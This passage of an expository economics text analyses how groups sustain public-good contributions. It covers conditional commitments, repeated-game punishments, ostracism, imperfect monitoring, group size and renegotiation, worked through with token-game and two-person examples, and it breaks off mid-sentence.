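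Later tests had similar results. In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022), contributions rose when people could make conditional commitments through a mediator. Oechssler (2026) reports in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* that the mechanism has worked in groups of 15. He and Georg Weizsäcker also used a variant to raise more than €60,000 for Ukraine. Donors promised to give *X* euros if at least *X* people promised at least that much.

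### Matching the average

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026), each player commits to a reaction function, a rule that assigns a contribution to every combination of contributions by the others. The players write these rules into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are running, and deposit the most they might have to pay. Another contract finds a set of contributions consistent with all the rules, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

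Their recommended rule for public goods is to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down to a whole number. If all four people in the token game do this, everyone contributing 10 is consistent with the rules, and each gets 16. A person who instead commits to contributing nothing brings everyone else down to nothing. A person who commits to 9 brings the others down to 9 and gets 15.4. If the others rounded up, they would stay at 10, and the person contributing 9 would get 16.6.

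Any other equal contribution, including zero, is also consistent with the matching rule. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the consistent outcome they like best, so the contract has to select the highest equal contribution. They also prove that, with four or more players, every outcome, even a bad one, is supported by some set of rules. They arrive at the matching rule by adding requirements of plausibility and caution.

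Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that matching the average, rounded down, is optimal only in a particular sense and for a narrow range of returns. It maximises the group's total payoff among the rules that never leave a person worse off than if nobody contributed. If people can contribute whole numbers up to *H*, this holds for a return λ to each person from each token when

$$\frac{1}{n}<\lambda<\frac{H}{nH-1}.$$

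For four people with 10 tokens each, the range is from 0.25 to about 0.256. At the upper limit, a person who contributes 10 when the others contribute 29 in total just breaks even. At the running example's return of 0.4, a person could safely contribute twice the others' average, so matching the average is more cautious than necessary, although everyone contributing 10 is still an equilibrium.

If each person can contribute only everything or nothing, *H* is 1 and the range for four people widens to between 1/4 and 1/3. Matching the average, rounded down, then means contributing only if all the others do, which is the four-person agreement.

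### What happens after a refusal

If the fourth person refuses to sign that agreement and the other three can replace it with one that requires only three, each of the three gets 12 instead of 10, and the refuser gets 22. Someone who foresees this will refuse, so the agreement fails unless it can bind the others even when they all want to replace it. Ordinary contracts do not do this, because the parties can cancel them by mutual consent. A smart contract cannot be changed, but once it has returned the deposits, the three can set up another. It could freeze the deposits for the rest of the round, which would be enough in the token game, but outside the laboratory people usually have other money they could put into a new agreement.

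In Oechssler's climate example, governments bind themselves through national laws, which parliaments can amend. If one country refuses and the others would gain by going ahead without it, the others have a strong incentive to amend their laws.

The threat needs no binding commitment if the remaining people would lose by contributing. For an agreement that requires everyone, this means that *n* people gain together but *n* − 1 do not, so the return must lie between 1/*n* and 1/(*n* − 1). With a return of 0.3, for example, three contributors would get 9 each and would rather keep their 10. In this range, the largest possible gain from full cooperation is small and shrinks as the group grows:

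| People in the group | Returns at which the threat needs no commitment | Largest gain per token contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.333 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.111 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.0101 | 1% |

When cooperation is worth more than this, the others still benefit from cooperating without one person, so their threat to stop is credible only if it is binding.

The conditional contribution mechanism binds people only within a round, so a refuser can wait for the others to lower their conditions. In the four-person game, someone who abandons full cooperation loses 6 tokens in the round when contributions collapse, then gains 6 in every later round if the others settle for three contributors. Reischmann's theory leaves this strategy out because people in it look back only at the last round. The temptation was much weaker in the Heidelberg game, where someone who left lost 20 points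 at once and gained at most 4 in each later round, so recovering the loss took at least five rounds. The high contribution rates there are therefore weak evidence about groups in which people gain quickly by waiting.

A refusal can also be a mistake. If each of four people willing to sign forgets one time in twenty, the agreement goes ahead 81 per cent of the time. With ten people this falls to 60 per cent, and with a hundred to 0.6 per cent. Requiring only three signatures out of four would allow for one mistake, but it would also let a deliberate free rider get 22, and the others may be unable to tell a mistake from free riding. Reischmann describes two older experiments on unanimity. In Vernon Smith's, published in 1979 and 1980, an auction for a public good did not perform significantly better than simpler rules once Smith counted the cases where unanimity failed. Banks and colleagues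 ran mechanisms with and without a unanimity rule in 1988 and found that the rule seemed to lower contributions overall.

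## Withdrawing future contributions as the penalty

In the token game, the three who signed the agreement would rather contribute without the fourth than not at all, so in a single round something has to bind them to their threat not to contribute. When the game is repeated, they can carry out the threat in the next round without being bound to it. Each expects the other two to stop contributing, and a person who expects nobody else to contribute does best to keep their tokens.

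A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that people would not carry out, because nobody has to carry it out as long as it works. Game theorists therefore use a stricter test for repeated games. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from it after any history of play, including one in which somebody has already cheated. The classic results assume that the game has no known last round, that people know one another's payoffs, and that everyone sees after each round what the others did.

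### Going back to the one-shot equilibrium

The simplest penalty comes from Friedman's (1971) *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). People follow an agreement until somebody deviates, then play the one-shot equilibrium in every later round. Suppose the agreement gives person *i* a payoff of $v_i$ in every round, and the one-shot equilibrium gives them $e_i$. If $v_i > e_i$ for every person, sufficiently patient people can sustain the agreement this way. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but they are also subgame-perfect, because once people have returned to the one-shot equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own choice.

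How patient they must be depends on $d_i$, the most that person *i* can get in one round by cheating while the others keep to the agreement. Keeping to it is worth $v_i/(1-\delta)$ today. Cheating is worth $d_i$ now plus $e_i$ in every later round, or $d_i + \delta e_i/(1-\delta)$. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{d_i - v_i}{d_i - e_i}.$$

In the token game this is (22 − 16)/(22 − 10) = 0.5.

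There is a more general way to reach the same number. A token in the pot returns *a* to its owner, so it costs them 1 − *a*. If person *i* contributes $c_i$ in every round and the others together contribute $C_{-i}$, a free rider saves $(1-a)c_i$ in every round, starting now, and loses $aC_{-i}$ in every round, starting with the next. Contributing is worthwhile if

$$(1-a)\,c_i \;\le\; \delta\, a\, C_{-i}.$$

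When all *n* people contribute the same amount, $C_{-i}$ is $(n-1)c_i$, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{1-a}{(n-1)\,a}.$$

With four people and a return of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. It doesn't depend on the size of the contribution, so people need to be just as patient to sustain contributions of one token each as contributions of ten. For a fixed *a*, larger groups have a lower threshold, but the return to each person often shrinks as people join. Slow or faulty detection raises the threshold.

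No other penalty could lower this threshold. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a sequence of contributions to be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With equal players and constant contributions, it reduces to the formula above. The condition also covers contributions that change over time, but these do not help an impatient group of equal players. In the token game, the only equilibrium when δ is below 0.5 is that nobody ever contributes. If δ were 0.4, for example, the discounted value of future contributions would have to grow by at least a quarter every round forever, which is impossible when each person has only 10 tokens a round.

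When people differ in patience, a group can ask less of its impatient members. If one of the four has a δ of 0.4, that person will contribute up to 8 tokens when the others contribute 10 each. The others, who now receive a little less, need a δ of about 0.54. In *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, Haag and Lagunoff (2002) find in a related game that a wider spread of discount factors around the same average lowers the highest average cooperation a group can sustain.

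The penalty is a return to the one-shot equilibrium, so anything that raises payoffs in that equilibrium weakens the penalty. İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, studies groups that enforce a low minimum and rely on voluntary contributions above it, as NATO does when it charges members for daily operations and asks them to volunteer for missions. The minimum helps cooperation by limiting how much a cheat can save, but it also raises the payoff that everyone falls back on. With logarithmic valuations, the harm outweighed the help in every case İriş calculated. For example, if four people each value an amount *G* of the good at 4 ln *G* and agree to pay the efficient 4 units each, they need a δ of 0.53 without a minimum and 0.65 with an enforced minimum of 2. In the linear token game the two effects cancel. With a minimum of 5 tokens,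 the best a cheat can get is 19 and the fallback is 13, so the threshold is still (19 − 16)/(19 − 13) = 0.5.

### Shutting the free rider out instead

If the group can exclude people from the pot, it has two alternatives to a collapse in contributions. It can exclude a free rider in the same round, which requires the organiser to see who has contributed before paying anything out, or it can identify the free rider afterwards and exclude them from the next round onwards.

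| Response to a free rider | Free rider's payoffs | Lowest δ that deters | Payoff of each of the other three afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in the same round | 10 | any | 12 |
| Exclusion from the next round, for ever | 22, then 10 | 0.5 | 12 if δ is at least 0.75, otherwise 10 |
| Everyone stops contributing | 22, then 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

Same-round exclusion deters even people who care nothing about the future, because they never get the 22 tokens from free-riding. Exclusion from the next round comes too late to take those tokens back. It is also no more severe than a collapse of cooperation, since in both cases the free rider keeps 10 tokens and receives nothing from the others. It therefore deters only people with a δ of at least 0.5, as a collapse does. Its advantage over a collapse is that the other three can go on cooperating and get 12 each.

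The remaining three can do this only if they are patient enough. One who cheated would get 18 now and 10 in every later round, instead of 12 in every round, so the threshold is (18 − 12)/(18 − 10) = 0.75. If δ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the threat of permanent exclusion still deters the first free rider, but if someone free rode anyway, cooperation among the remaining three would fail too. A temporary exclusion can work at a lower δ. Suppose the group excludes a free rider for two rounds and then readmits them, and everyone stops contributing for good if one of the three cheats in the meantime. A δ of 0.62 is then enough, because the three can look forward to getting 16 again once the free rider returns.

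Later exclusion is more severe than a collapse when it takes away something besides the pot. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) illustrate this in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* with a tribe whose hunters share their meat with people who stay behind to fish. Nobody hunts until the elders drive out those who avoid the hunt, and an outcast loses the lake as well as the meat. In their model, a person would rather be in the group than outside it even if no member cooperates. The token game lacks this feature, since a player earns 10 whether excluded or in a group where nobody contributes.

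Ostracism can work even when everyone knows which round is the last, if membership brings a benefit that doesn't depend on contributions. Suppose this benefit is worth 12 tokens a round and the game has ten rounds. Nobody contributes in round ten, so the others lose nothing by excluding someone from it, but the excluded person loses 12 tokens. A free rider in round nine gains only 6, so a person with a discount factor δ of 0.5 or more has no reason to free ride.

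In earlier rounds, the group loses something when it expels a contributor, so members might prefer not to expel an offender. Under Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's strategy, members therefore also expel anyone who fails to vote against an offender. A lenient member shares the benefit of leniency with the whole group but bears the penalty alone. One vote is enough to expel someone, and the expulsion lasts a single round.

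### Penalties harsher than the one-shot equilibrium

Reversion works only if everyone does worse in the one-shot equilibrium than under the agreement. A person who free rides in that equilibrium may like it better, and then the group needs a harsher threat. The harshest possible threat is to hold someone to their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a person who responds as well as possible. If $g_i$ is the payoff of person *i*, who chooses $a_i$ while the others choose $a_{-i}$, it is

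$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{a_{-i}}\;\max_{a_i}\; g_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

In the token game, the worst the others can do to a person is contribute nothing, and that person's best response is to keep all 10 tokens. The minmax payoff is therefore 10, the same as in the one-shot equilibrium.

Game theorists had long known the folk theorem, which says that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax in a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on a threat to hold anyone who deviates to the minmax forever. That threat may not be credible, because carrying it out can hurt the punishers more than the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which the player being punished gets 0 a round and the punisher gets −2. The punisher will carry out the punishment only if refusing would bring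 a longer one, and whoever inflicts that one must face a still longer one for refusing. This escalation fails if players discount the future, because very distant punishments count for almost nothing.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the theorem still holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium, with one condition on groups of three or more. After any deviation, two players can simultaneously hold each other to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

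With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to their minmax payoff at once. In that case, the group punishes only the person who deviated, for long enough to cancel their gain. It then moves to an outcome that gives each punisher a slightly higher payoff than they would otherwise have received. Anyone who shirks during the punishment is punished next and loses this bonus.

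The bonus is possible only if the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose between two options, and all of them get 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but because all three always get the same payoff, no equilibrium of the repeated game gives anyone less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are. To exclude such cases, Fudenberg and Maskin assume that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The token game meets this condition, because the four contributions can be adjusted to raise or lower any one person's payoff without changing the others'. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) weakened the assumption to require only that no two players have the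 same preferences over everything that could happen.

A strategy has to specify what happens after every possible history, but Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, shows that these penalties can be simple. Any path of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce, at least when people do not randomise, is also the outcome of a plan with *n* + 1 paths: the one the group wants to follow, and one punishment for each of the *n* players. A player who deviates faces the same punishment whatever they did and whenever they did it, and deviating from their own punishment restarts it. For the four people in the token game, the plan has five paths, and the four punishments can all be the same collapse.

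### Ann and Ben over many rounds

Ann and Ben, who value an amount *y* of the good at 2 ln *y* and 3 ln *y*, need one of these harsher penalties. Saijo and Yamato analyse this example for a single round, so the repeated-play figures below are an extension and not their results. Suppose Ann receives 3 units of money and Ben 4 in every round, the good lasts one round, and they contribute at the same time. They agree to provide the efficient 5 units, with Ann paying 2 and Ben paying 3, which gives Ann a payoff of 4.219 and Ben 5.828.

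The threat of reverting to the one-shot equilibrium cannot sustain this agreement, however patient Ann is. In that equilibrium, Ben pays for 3 units and Ann pays nothing, so Ann gets 5.197. She would get the same amount in the round in which she cheated and in every later round, so she prefers the threatened penalty to the agreement.

Dividing the cost differently barely helps. Ann prefers the agreement to the one-shot equilibrium only if she pays no more than 1.02 of the 5 units, so Ben would have to put in practically all of his 4. If Ann pays 1 and Ben pays 4, reversion sustains the efficient amount, but only if δ is at least 0.96.

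The alternative is for Ben to stop paying altogether when Ann cheats. Ann then does best by buying 2 units herself, which leaves her with 2.386, her minmax payoff. Following Abreu's scheme, the plan has three paths:

- Ann pays 2 and Ben pays 3, as long as both do so.
- If Ann deviates, she pays 2 and Ben pays nothing from then on.
- If Ben deviates, he pays 3 and Ann pays nothing from then on.

If either person later deviates from any of the three paths, play moves to that person's punishment. The plan is subgame-perfect only if neither person can gain by deviating from any of these paths.

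| Path | Person | Payoff from complying | Best deviation | Payoff in later rounds after deviating | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | Ann | 4.219 | pay 0, get 5.197 | 2.386 | 0.348 |
| Both pay | Ben | 5.828 | pay 1, get 6.296 | 4.296 | 0.234 |
| Ann's punishment | Ann | 2.386 | none that gains | 2.386 | any |
| Ann's punishment | Ben | 6.079 | pay 1, get 6.296 | 4.296 | 0.108 |
| Ben's punishment | Ann | 5.197 | none that gains | 2.386 | any |
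| Ben's punishment | Ben | 4.296 | none that gains | 4.296 | any |

If Ben cheats, he does best to pay 1 rather than nothing. Ann's 2 units are already in place and he values a third at 1.5, so he buys it and stops there. He faces the same temptation while punishing Ann, when he is supposed to pay nothing but would gain by adding one unit to her 2. The gain is small, and having to pay for 3 units alone from then on deters him if δ is at least 0.108. Ben's own punishment is the one-shot equilibrium, so neither of them can gain by deviating from it.

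The plan works whenever δ is at least 0.348, the level needed to keep Ann from cheating. No other penalty could lower this figure for the same division of the cost, because no penalty can push Ann below her minmax payoff. A different division could lower it. If Ann pays 1.66 and Ben pays 3.34, they need to be about equally patient, and a δ of 0.28 is enough for both.

In a single round, no division of the cost could get both to join. Repetition changes the comparison that each of them makes. If $p_i$ is the payoff in person *i*'s punishment, the condition for keeping to the agreement, averaged over all rounds, is

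$$v_i \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,d_i + \delta\,p_i.$$

At δ = 0, only the payoff from cheating counts, and Ann fails the test, as she failed the voluntary participation condition. As δ approaches 1, only the punishment counts. If Ben could fence Ann off from the units he buys, she would also buy 2 for herself and get 2.386. A complete withdrawal by the others leaves a person exactly as badly off as exclusion from what they provide. But withdrawal comes a round late, and it differs from exclusion in how much the people who carry it out lose.

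Punishing can leave the punisher better off. While punishing Ann, Ben gets 6.079, more than the 5.828 he gets under the agreement, because he benefits from her 2 units without contributing. He therefore has no reason to accept the old terms if Ann offers to resume them. She would have to contribute at least 2.25 of the 5 units for him to agree. In the token game, by contrast, everyone loses 6 tokens a round when contributions collapse. The threat is easier to doubt there because all four would gain by agreeing to forget the offence.

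### What a designer can add

Universal free riding remains an equilibrium however patient people are. Friedman and Oprea (2012) write in *A Continuous Dilemma* that the insight that patient pairs can sustain cooperation seems to go back to John Nash, and that such pairs can "just as easily" sustain universal defection. Patient groups can also sustain agreements between these extremes, such as contributing one token each, or five, and lopsided ones. If δ is at least 0.75, three people can contribute 10 each forever while the fourth contributes nothing and gets 22, because the three would be worse off if they stopped.

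A designer without any power to compel or exclude can still propose one of these equilibria. The economist David Kreps, quoted in *The role of decentralized punishment* from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reads the folk theorem as showing how repetition enlarges the set of self-enforcing agreements. On this reading, people who can talk beforehand choose from that set. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) similarly interprets climate negotiations as a way for countries to coordinate on a good equilibrium. The proposal does not need legal force, because following it is in each person's interest once they expect the others to follow it. But everyone must have the same proposal in mind, since a group with two competing plans may follow neither.

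The penalty has to be part of the proposal. If Ann knows only that she and Ben should pay 2 and 3, she may expect him to go on buying 3 units after she stops, as he would in the one-shot equilibrium. Ben's plan to pay nothing deters her only if she knows about it. Ben also needs to know that he will be punished if he softens it. By Abreu's result, the proposal for Ann and Ben needs to specify only the three paths above and the rule that whoever deviated last is punished. Including these in the rules makes the agreement a dynamic mechanism.

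A designer can also keep the records on which penalties depend. People may not be willing to report offences themselves, as *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows. In its model, people deal with one another in pairs, and nobody outside a pair sees what happens in it. Suppose one of three people cheats a partner. The victim is supposed to warn the third person, and both are then supposed to shun the cheat for ever. But the victim has just lost one of two relationships and so has less to lose in the other. The third person, who suspects nothing, is still making the high effort that the threat of shunning supports, so the victim does better by keeping quiet and cheating the third person too.

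Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism based on victims' reports never does better than leaving each pair to enforce its own bargain. The same three players could sustain twice as much effort if they were forced to reveal everything. Letting offenders back in after a time partly solves the problem, because a victim who expects to deal with the offender again has more to lose. A public record of contributions solves it more directly, because no victim has to decide whether to speak up.

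The record must also distinguish an offence from a penalty. When Ben pays nothing in order to punish Ann, a bare tally of his payments looks the same as if he had cheated. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) proves that in groups with only simple records of past play, the only strict equilibrium (one in which everyone would lose by changing) is that nobody ever contributes, if each extra contribution is worth less than the one before, as it is with Ann and Ben's good. Cooperation can survive on simple records if extra contributions become sufficiently more valuable as others contribute. For other goods, the record must also show why a person withheld their contribution.

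To write Ann and Ben's three paths, a designer must know that Ann would buy 2 units alone and Ben would buy 3. These amounts follow from how much each of them values the good. If only Ann knows her own valuation, she has a reason to understate it.

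## Group size, detection and forgiveness

In the token game, the threat to stop contributing deters a free rider whose δ is at least 0.5. This threshold applies to a group of four who see every contribution and would carry out the threat. It changes with group size, what members can observe, and how tempted they are to forgive.

### More members

With *n* people and a return of *a* to each from every token, the threshold is (1 − *a*)/((*n* − 1)*a*), so the effect of size depends on how *a* changes as people join. A new listener takes nothing away from a radio broadcast, so *a* can stay at 0.4. A free rider then still saves 6 tokens a round but puts more people's contributions at risk, and the threshold for ten people is only 0.17. If each token instead returns 1.6 in total, however many members share it, ten members get 0.16 each. A free rider then saves 8.4 tokens a round and stands to lose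 14.4, so the threshold is 0.58. This threshold keeps rising with size but never passes 1/1.6 = 0.625.

Returns are constant in the token game, but the marginal value of most goods falls as their amount grows. In *The effect of group size on public good provision*, Pecorino (1999) studied people who value money at face value, as Ann and Ben do, and found that the critical discount factor falls to zero as the group grows, if the amount of the good stays the same. For example, if four people each value an amount *G* at 4 ln *G*, the efficient amount is 16 units, and each pays 4. If a hundred such people share the cost of the same 16 units, each pays 0.16. Someone who cheats then saves at most 0.16 and risks a return to the one-shot equilibrium, in which the whole group provides only 4 units.

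But a hundred people would want more than 16 units. If they provide the efficient amount, each still pays 4, and the threshold falls more slowly. Pecorino let provision adjust this way for one form of these preferences and for Cobb-Douglas preferences, and found that sufficiently patient people could still cooperate as the group grows without bound.

| People | Tokens, 0.4 to each person | Tokens, 1.6 in total | Logarithmic good, 16 units | Logarithmic good, efficient amount |
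|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Small fixed costs of taking part can overturn these results. Suppose an industry can win a tariff worth 1,000 a year to its firms by spending 400 on lobbying, and each firm must also spend 8 on sending someone to meetings. With ten firms, each gains 100, pays 40 + 8 and is 52 better off. With a hundred firms, each gains 10, pays 4 + 8 and is 2 worse off. No threat can then sustain the agreement, because the firms would rather see it collapse. Each firm's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, but its meeting cost does not. Where each person's gain does not shrink with group size, a small fixed cost matters much less. A fixed cost of 1 token a round raises the threshold in the four-person token game from 0.5 to 0.58, and the limit for large groups that share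 a total return of 1.6 from 0.625 to 0.69.

Group size can also matter when members differ in patience. In Haag and Lagunoff's model, each member chooses a single level of cooperation, from 0 to 100 per cent, with everyone else, and payoffs add up over all the pairs. Suppose two full cooperators get 4 each, someone who exploits a cooperator gets 10, and the person exploited loses 5. If everyone has a δ of 0.55, the highest average cooperation a group can sustain is 50 per cent, whatever its size. If one member of a pair has a δ of 0.65 and the other 0.45, the pair can sustain only 41 per cent. A group of four with the same mix can sustain 46 per cent, and the maximum approaches 50 per cent as the group grows.

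In a pair with one patient and one impatient member, the patient member has only an impatient partner. In a group of four with two of each, that person also has a patient fellow member and so cooperates more. The impatient members' fellow members are now slightly less patient on average, but the impatient members react less because they care less about what happens later. Haag and Lagunoff prove that growth raises cooperation in this way if the members who cooperate only partly are patient enough on average. If every member's patience is below Haag and Lagunoff's cut-off, growth lowers cooperation.

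### Cheating that goes unnoticed

All these thresholds assume that everyone sees every contribution, which Haag and Lagunoff concede is harder to believe of a large group. Harstad relaxes the assumption by supposing that the others notice a violation with probability *q*, punish it for *T* rounds and then resume cooperation. Recall that *v* is a person's payoff under the agreement, *d* the payoff from cheating once and *e* the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium. Rearranged, his condition for compliance is

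$$d - v \;\le\; q\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)\,(v - e).$$

The left side is the gain from cheating. The right side is the loss in each round of punishment, discounted and multiplied by the chance that the punishment happens. In the token game both differences are 6, so the sum in brackets must be at least 1/*q*.

| Chance that the others notice | Three rounds of punishment | Five rounds | Permanent |
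|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 25% | never | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A three-round punishment deters violations nearly as well as a permanent one if the others notice every violation. If they notice only one in four, it deters nobody, however patient, because the expected loss is at most three quarters of the gain. In the token game, a punishment has to last longer than 1/*q* rounds to deter anyone, where *q* is the probability that the others notice a violation.

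Poor detection also limits how much a group can ask of its members. In the token game, the size of the contribution does not affect the threshold. In Harstad's climate example, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so modest promises are easier to keep. With a δ of 0.5 and permanent punishment, countries can sustain the efficient cut if they notice every violation, two thirds of it if they notice half, and 40 per cent of it if they notice a quarter. Harstad therefore concludes that better monitoring allows deeper cuts.

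Returning to the one-shot equilibrium has an advantage when information is poor because, as Harstad points out, countries need to know only that total pollution is too high, not who broke the agreement. But totals also vary for innocent reasons, and the larger the group, the less one member's behaviour stands out.

Suppose that each contributed token returns 1.6 in total to the group, and that members contribute either 10 tokens or nothing. They see only a tally of contributors, which misses each contributor one time in ten, and they stop contributing for good if it falls too low. Four people do best to stop whenever the tally is below four. This always catches a cheat, but it also ends contributions in 34 per cent of rounds in which everyone contributes, so the δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.76. Ten people do best to stop at a tally of seven or fewer, which needs a δ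 of 0.96. A hundred people would have to set the cut-off as low as 73 to avoid constant false alarms. One cheat changes the chance of reaching that cut-off so little that δ would have to exceed 0.9999999.

Economists have proved general versions of this result. Edward Green showed in 1980 that in large markets where everyone sees only a noisy aggregate, firms behave roughly as they would if the market met only once. In 2000, Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky showed that when some independent chance affects what each person does, people's average influence on a collective outcome falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the group's size. More recently, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that if people's impatience is large relative to the information that monitoring yields per member, they play almost as in a one-shot game in every equilibrium, whatever the penalties.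 They also found that cooperation is much harder to sustain if rewards and penalties fall on everyone together.

In a larger group, a tally has two disadvantages: it spreads the same evidence over more people, and it allows only collective punishment. A list of names can grow with the group, so a list of a hundred names gives as much evidence about each person as a list of four, if both have an error rate of one in ten.

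Poor information does not always favour the smallest groups. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models groups whose members are sometimes unable to contribute, and nobody else can tell whether they were unable or unwilling. In one example, a file-sharing network, each member has some probability of finding a rare file in each round. Sharing it is a burden and brings the owner no benefit, but one copy is enough for everybody. Members see only whether a file appeared. If none did, they stop sharing for a while, even if nobody held one back.

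Suppose each member has a file with probability one in five, sharing it lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises that of each member who lacks one by 10, and the group stops sharing for good after a round in which no file is shared. By Wang and Zudenkova's condition, two members need a δ of 0.68 to cooperate, five need 0.40, ten need 0.56 and twenty need 0.91. In a pair, a member without a file can seldom get one from the other, so future cooperation is worth little. In a group of twenty, cooperation is worth a lot, but one person who holds back a file will almost certainly go unnoticed, because somebody else will share one. Medium-sized groups balance these two effects. If members have a file more than half the time and the loss from sharing is small enough, each additional member makes cooperation harder.

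Larger or less patient groups also need longer punishments. In this example, five very patient members can deter withholding by suspending sharing for one round, whereas twenty need eleven rounds. Longer suspensions are more wasteful because, in equilibrium, every suspension punishes people who did nothing wrong.

Olson's claim that large groups provide less of a public good therefore depends on more than their size. With a pure public good and a reliable record of who contributed, the threat to withdraw contributions can work better in a large group than in a small one. Size hurts when members divide a fixed benefit, when the costs of taking part do not shrink as the group grows, or when a larger group makes it harder to see what individuals do. *The failures of collective action* (Cesi and Gorini, 2014) finds, in a repeated version of Olson's theory, that people are less willing to contribute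 when others are harder to monitor, even if the group stays the same size. Laboratory evidence does not settle the matter in Olson's favour either, since Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found that groups of up to 100 could provide a public good as small groups do.

### Punishments that the group would rather cancel

Even after a clear offence, the four token players may not carry out the punishment, because all of them would gain by calling off the collapse in contributions. Subgame perfection does not prevent them from agreeing to start again, and a free rider who expects them to do so will not be deterred.

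Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that it is inconsistent to believe that people can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start but not after an offence. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories gives everyone strictly more than another. The collapse in the token game fails this test because the original agreement is also one of the continuations, and all four players prefer it.

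Ann and Ben's plan passes because whichever of them carries out a punishment prefers it to the agreement, so they would never both agree to forget the offence. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem for two players generalises this. Patient players can sustain an agreement if, for each player, some combination of actions holds that player below their agreed payoff and leaves the other at least as well off as under the agreement. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. Ann and Ben's plan does not depend on the repair, since it meets the definition directly.

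Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-person game with finitely many actions has an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient. Weak renegotiation-proofness does not guarantee efficiency, though, because universal free riding also satisfies it. That equilibrium prescribes the same actions after every history, so the players have no better continuation to return to.

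Larger groups have more difficulty finding a punishment that those who carry it out prefer to forgiveness. Suppose one of the four token players free rides, then contributes 10 in the next round as a penance. If the other three contribute nothing in that round, each gets 14, which is less than the 16 they would get by forgiving. If only two of them hold back and the third contributes alongside the offender, the two get 18 each and will not agree to cancel the punishment. The offender gets 8, which is 8 less than under the agreement, so a δ of 0.75 is enough to deter free riding. The same δ is enough to make the offender accept the penance if refusing brings another round of it. The third person also gets 8, and contributes only because holding back would make them the next offender.

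If each token pays 1.6 in total and the punishment lasts one round, the threshold rises towards 1 as the group grows. The more people withhold contributions, the more the offender loses, but if too many do so, the punishers would all rather forgive.

| People | Everyone stops for ever | Those who punish prefer it to forgiving | "Generous" strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
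| 100 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column comes from *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019), which studies strategies that tie a player's own payoff to the average payoff of the others. A generous one lets the player who uses it bear most of any shortfall from full cooperation. Such strategies can form an equilibrium only if δ is at least

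$$\frac{(n-r)(n-1)}{(n-1)^2+(r-1)},$$

where *r* is the total return per token. For two people this equals the threshold for a permanent collapse, 0.25 at a return of 1.6. As the group grows, leniency demands far more patience than severity does.

The economist Scott Barrett introduced renegotiation-proofness to the study of environmental treaties in the 1990s and reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion. Countries can threaten universal defection if one of them cheats, but a treaty with many members cannot rely on that threat if they would drop it as soon as they had to carry it out.

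The test may be too strict, however. It assumes that proposing to renegotiate has no consequences for the proposer, but the group can respond to a proposal as it can to any other action. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* adds a stage to the end of each round in which one player may propose a new plan. The others can then reject even a plan that would benefit everyone, if rejection leads to an outcome that rewards them and harms the proposer. In the token game, the group could treat whoever proposes an amnesty as the next offender. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe similarly expels members who fail to vote against an offender, and both rules depend on people expecting others to enforce them.

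### Making the offender pay more

Another solution is to keep the total contribution unchanged during the punishment and shift the burden. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a rule they call Linear Compensation. Each member starts with an agreed target. After every round, each member's next liability is

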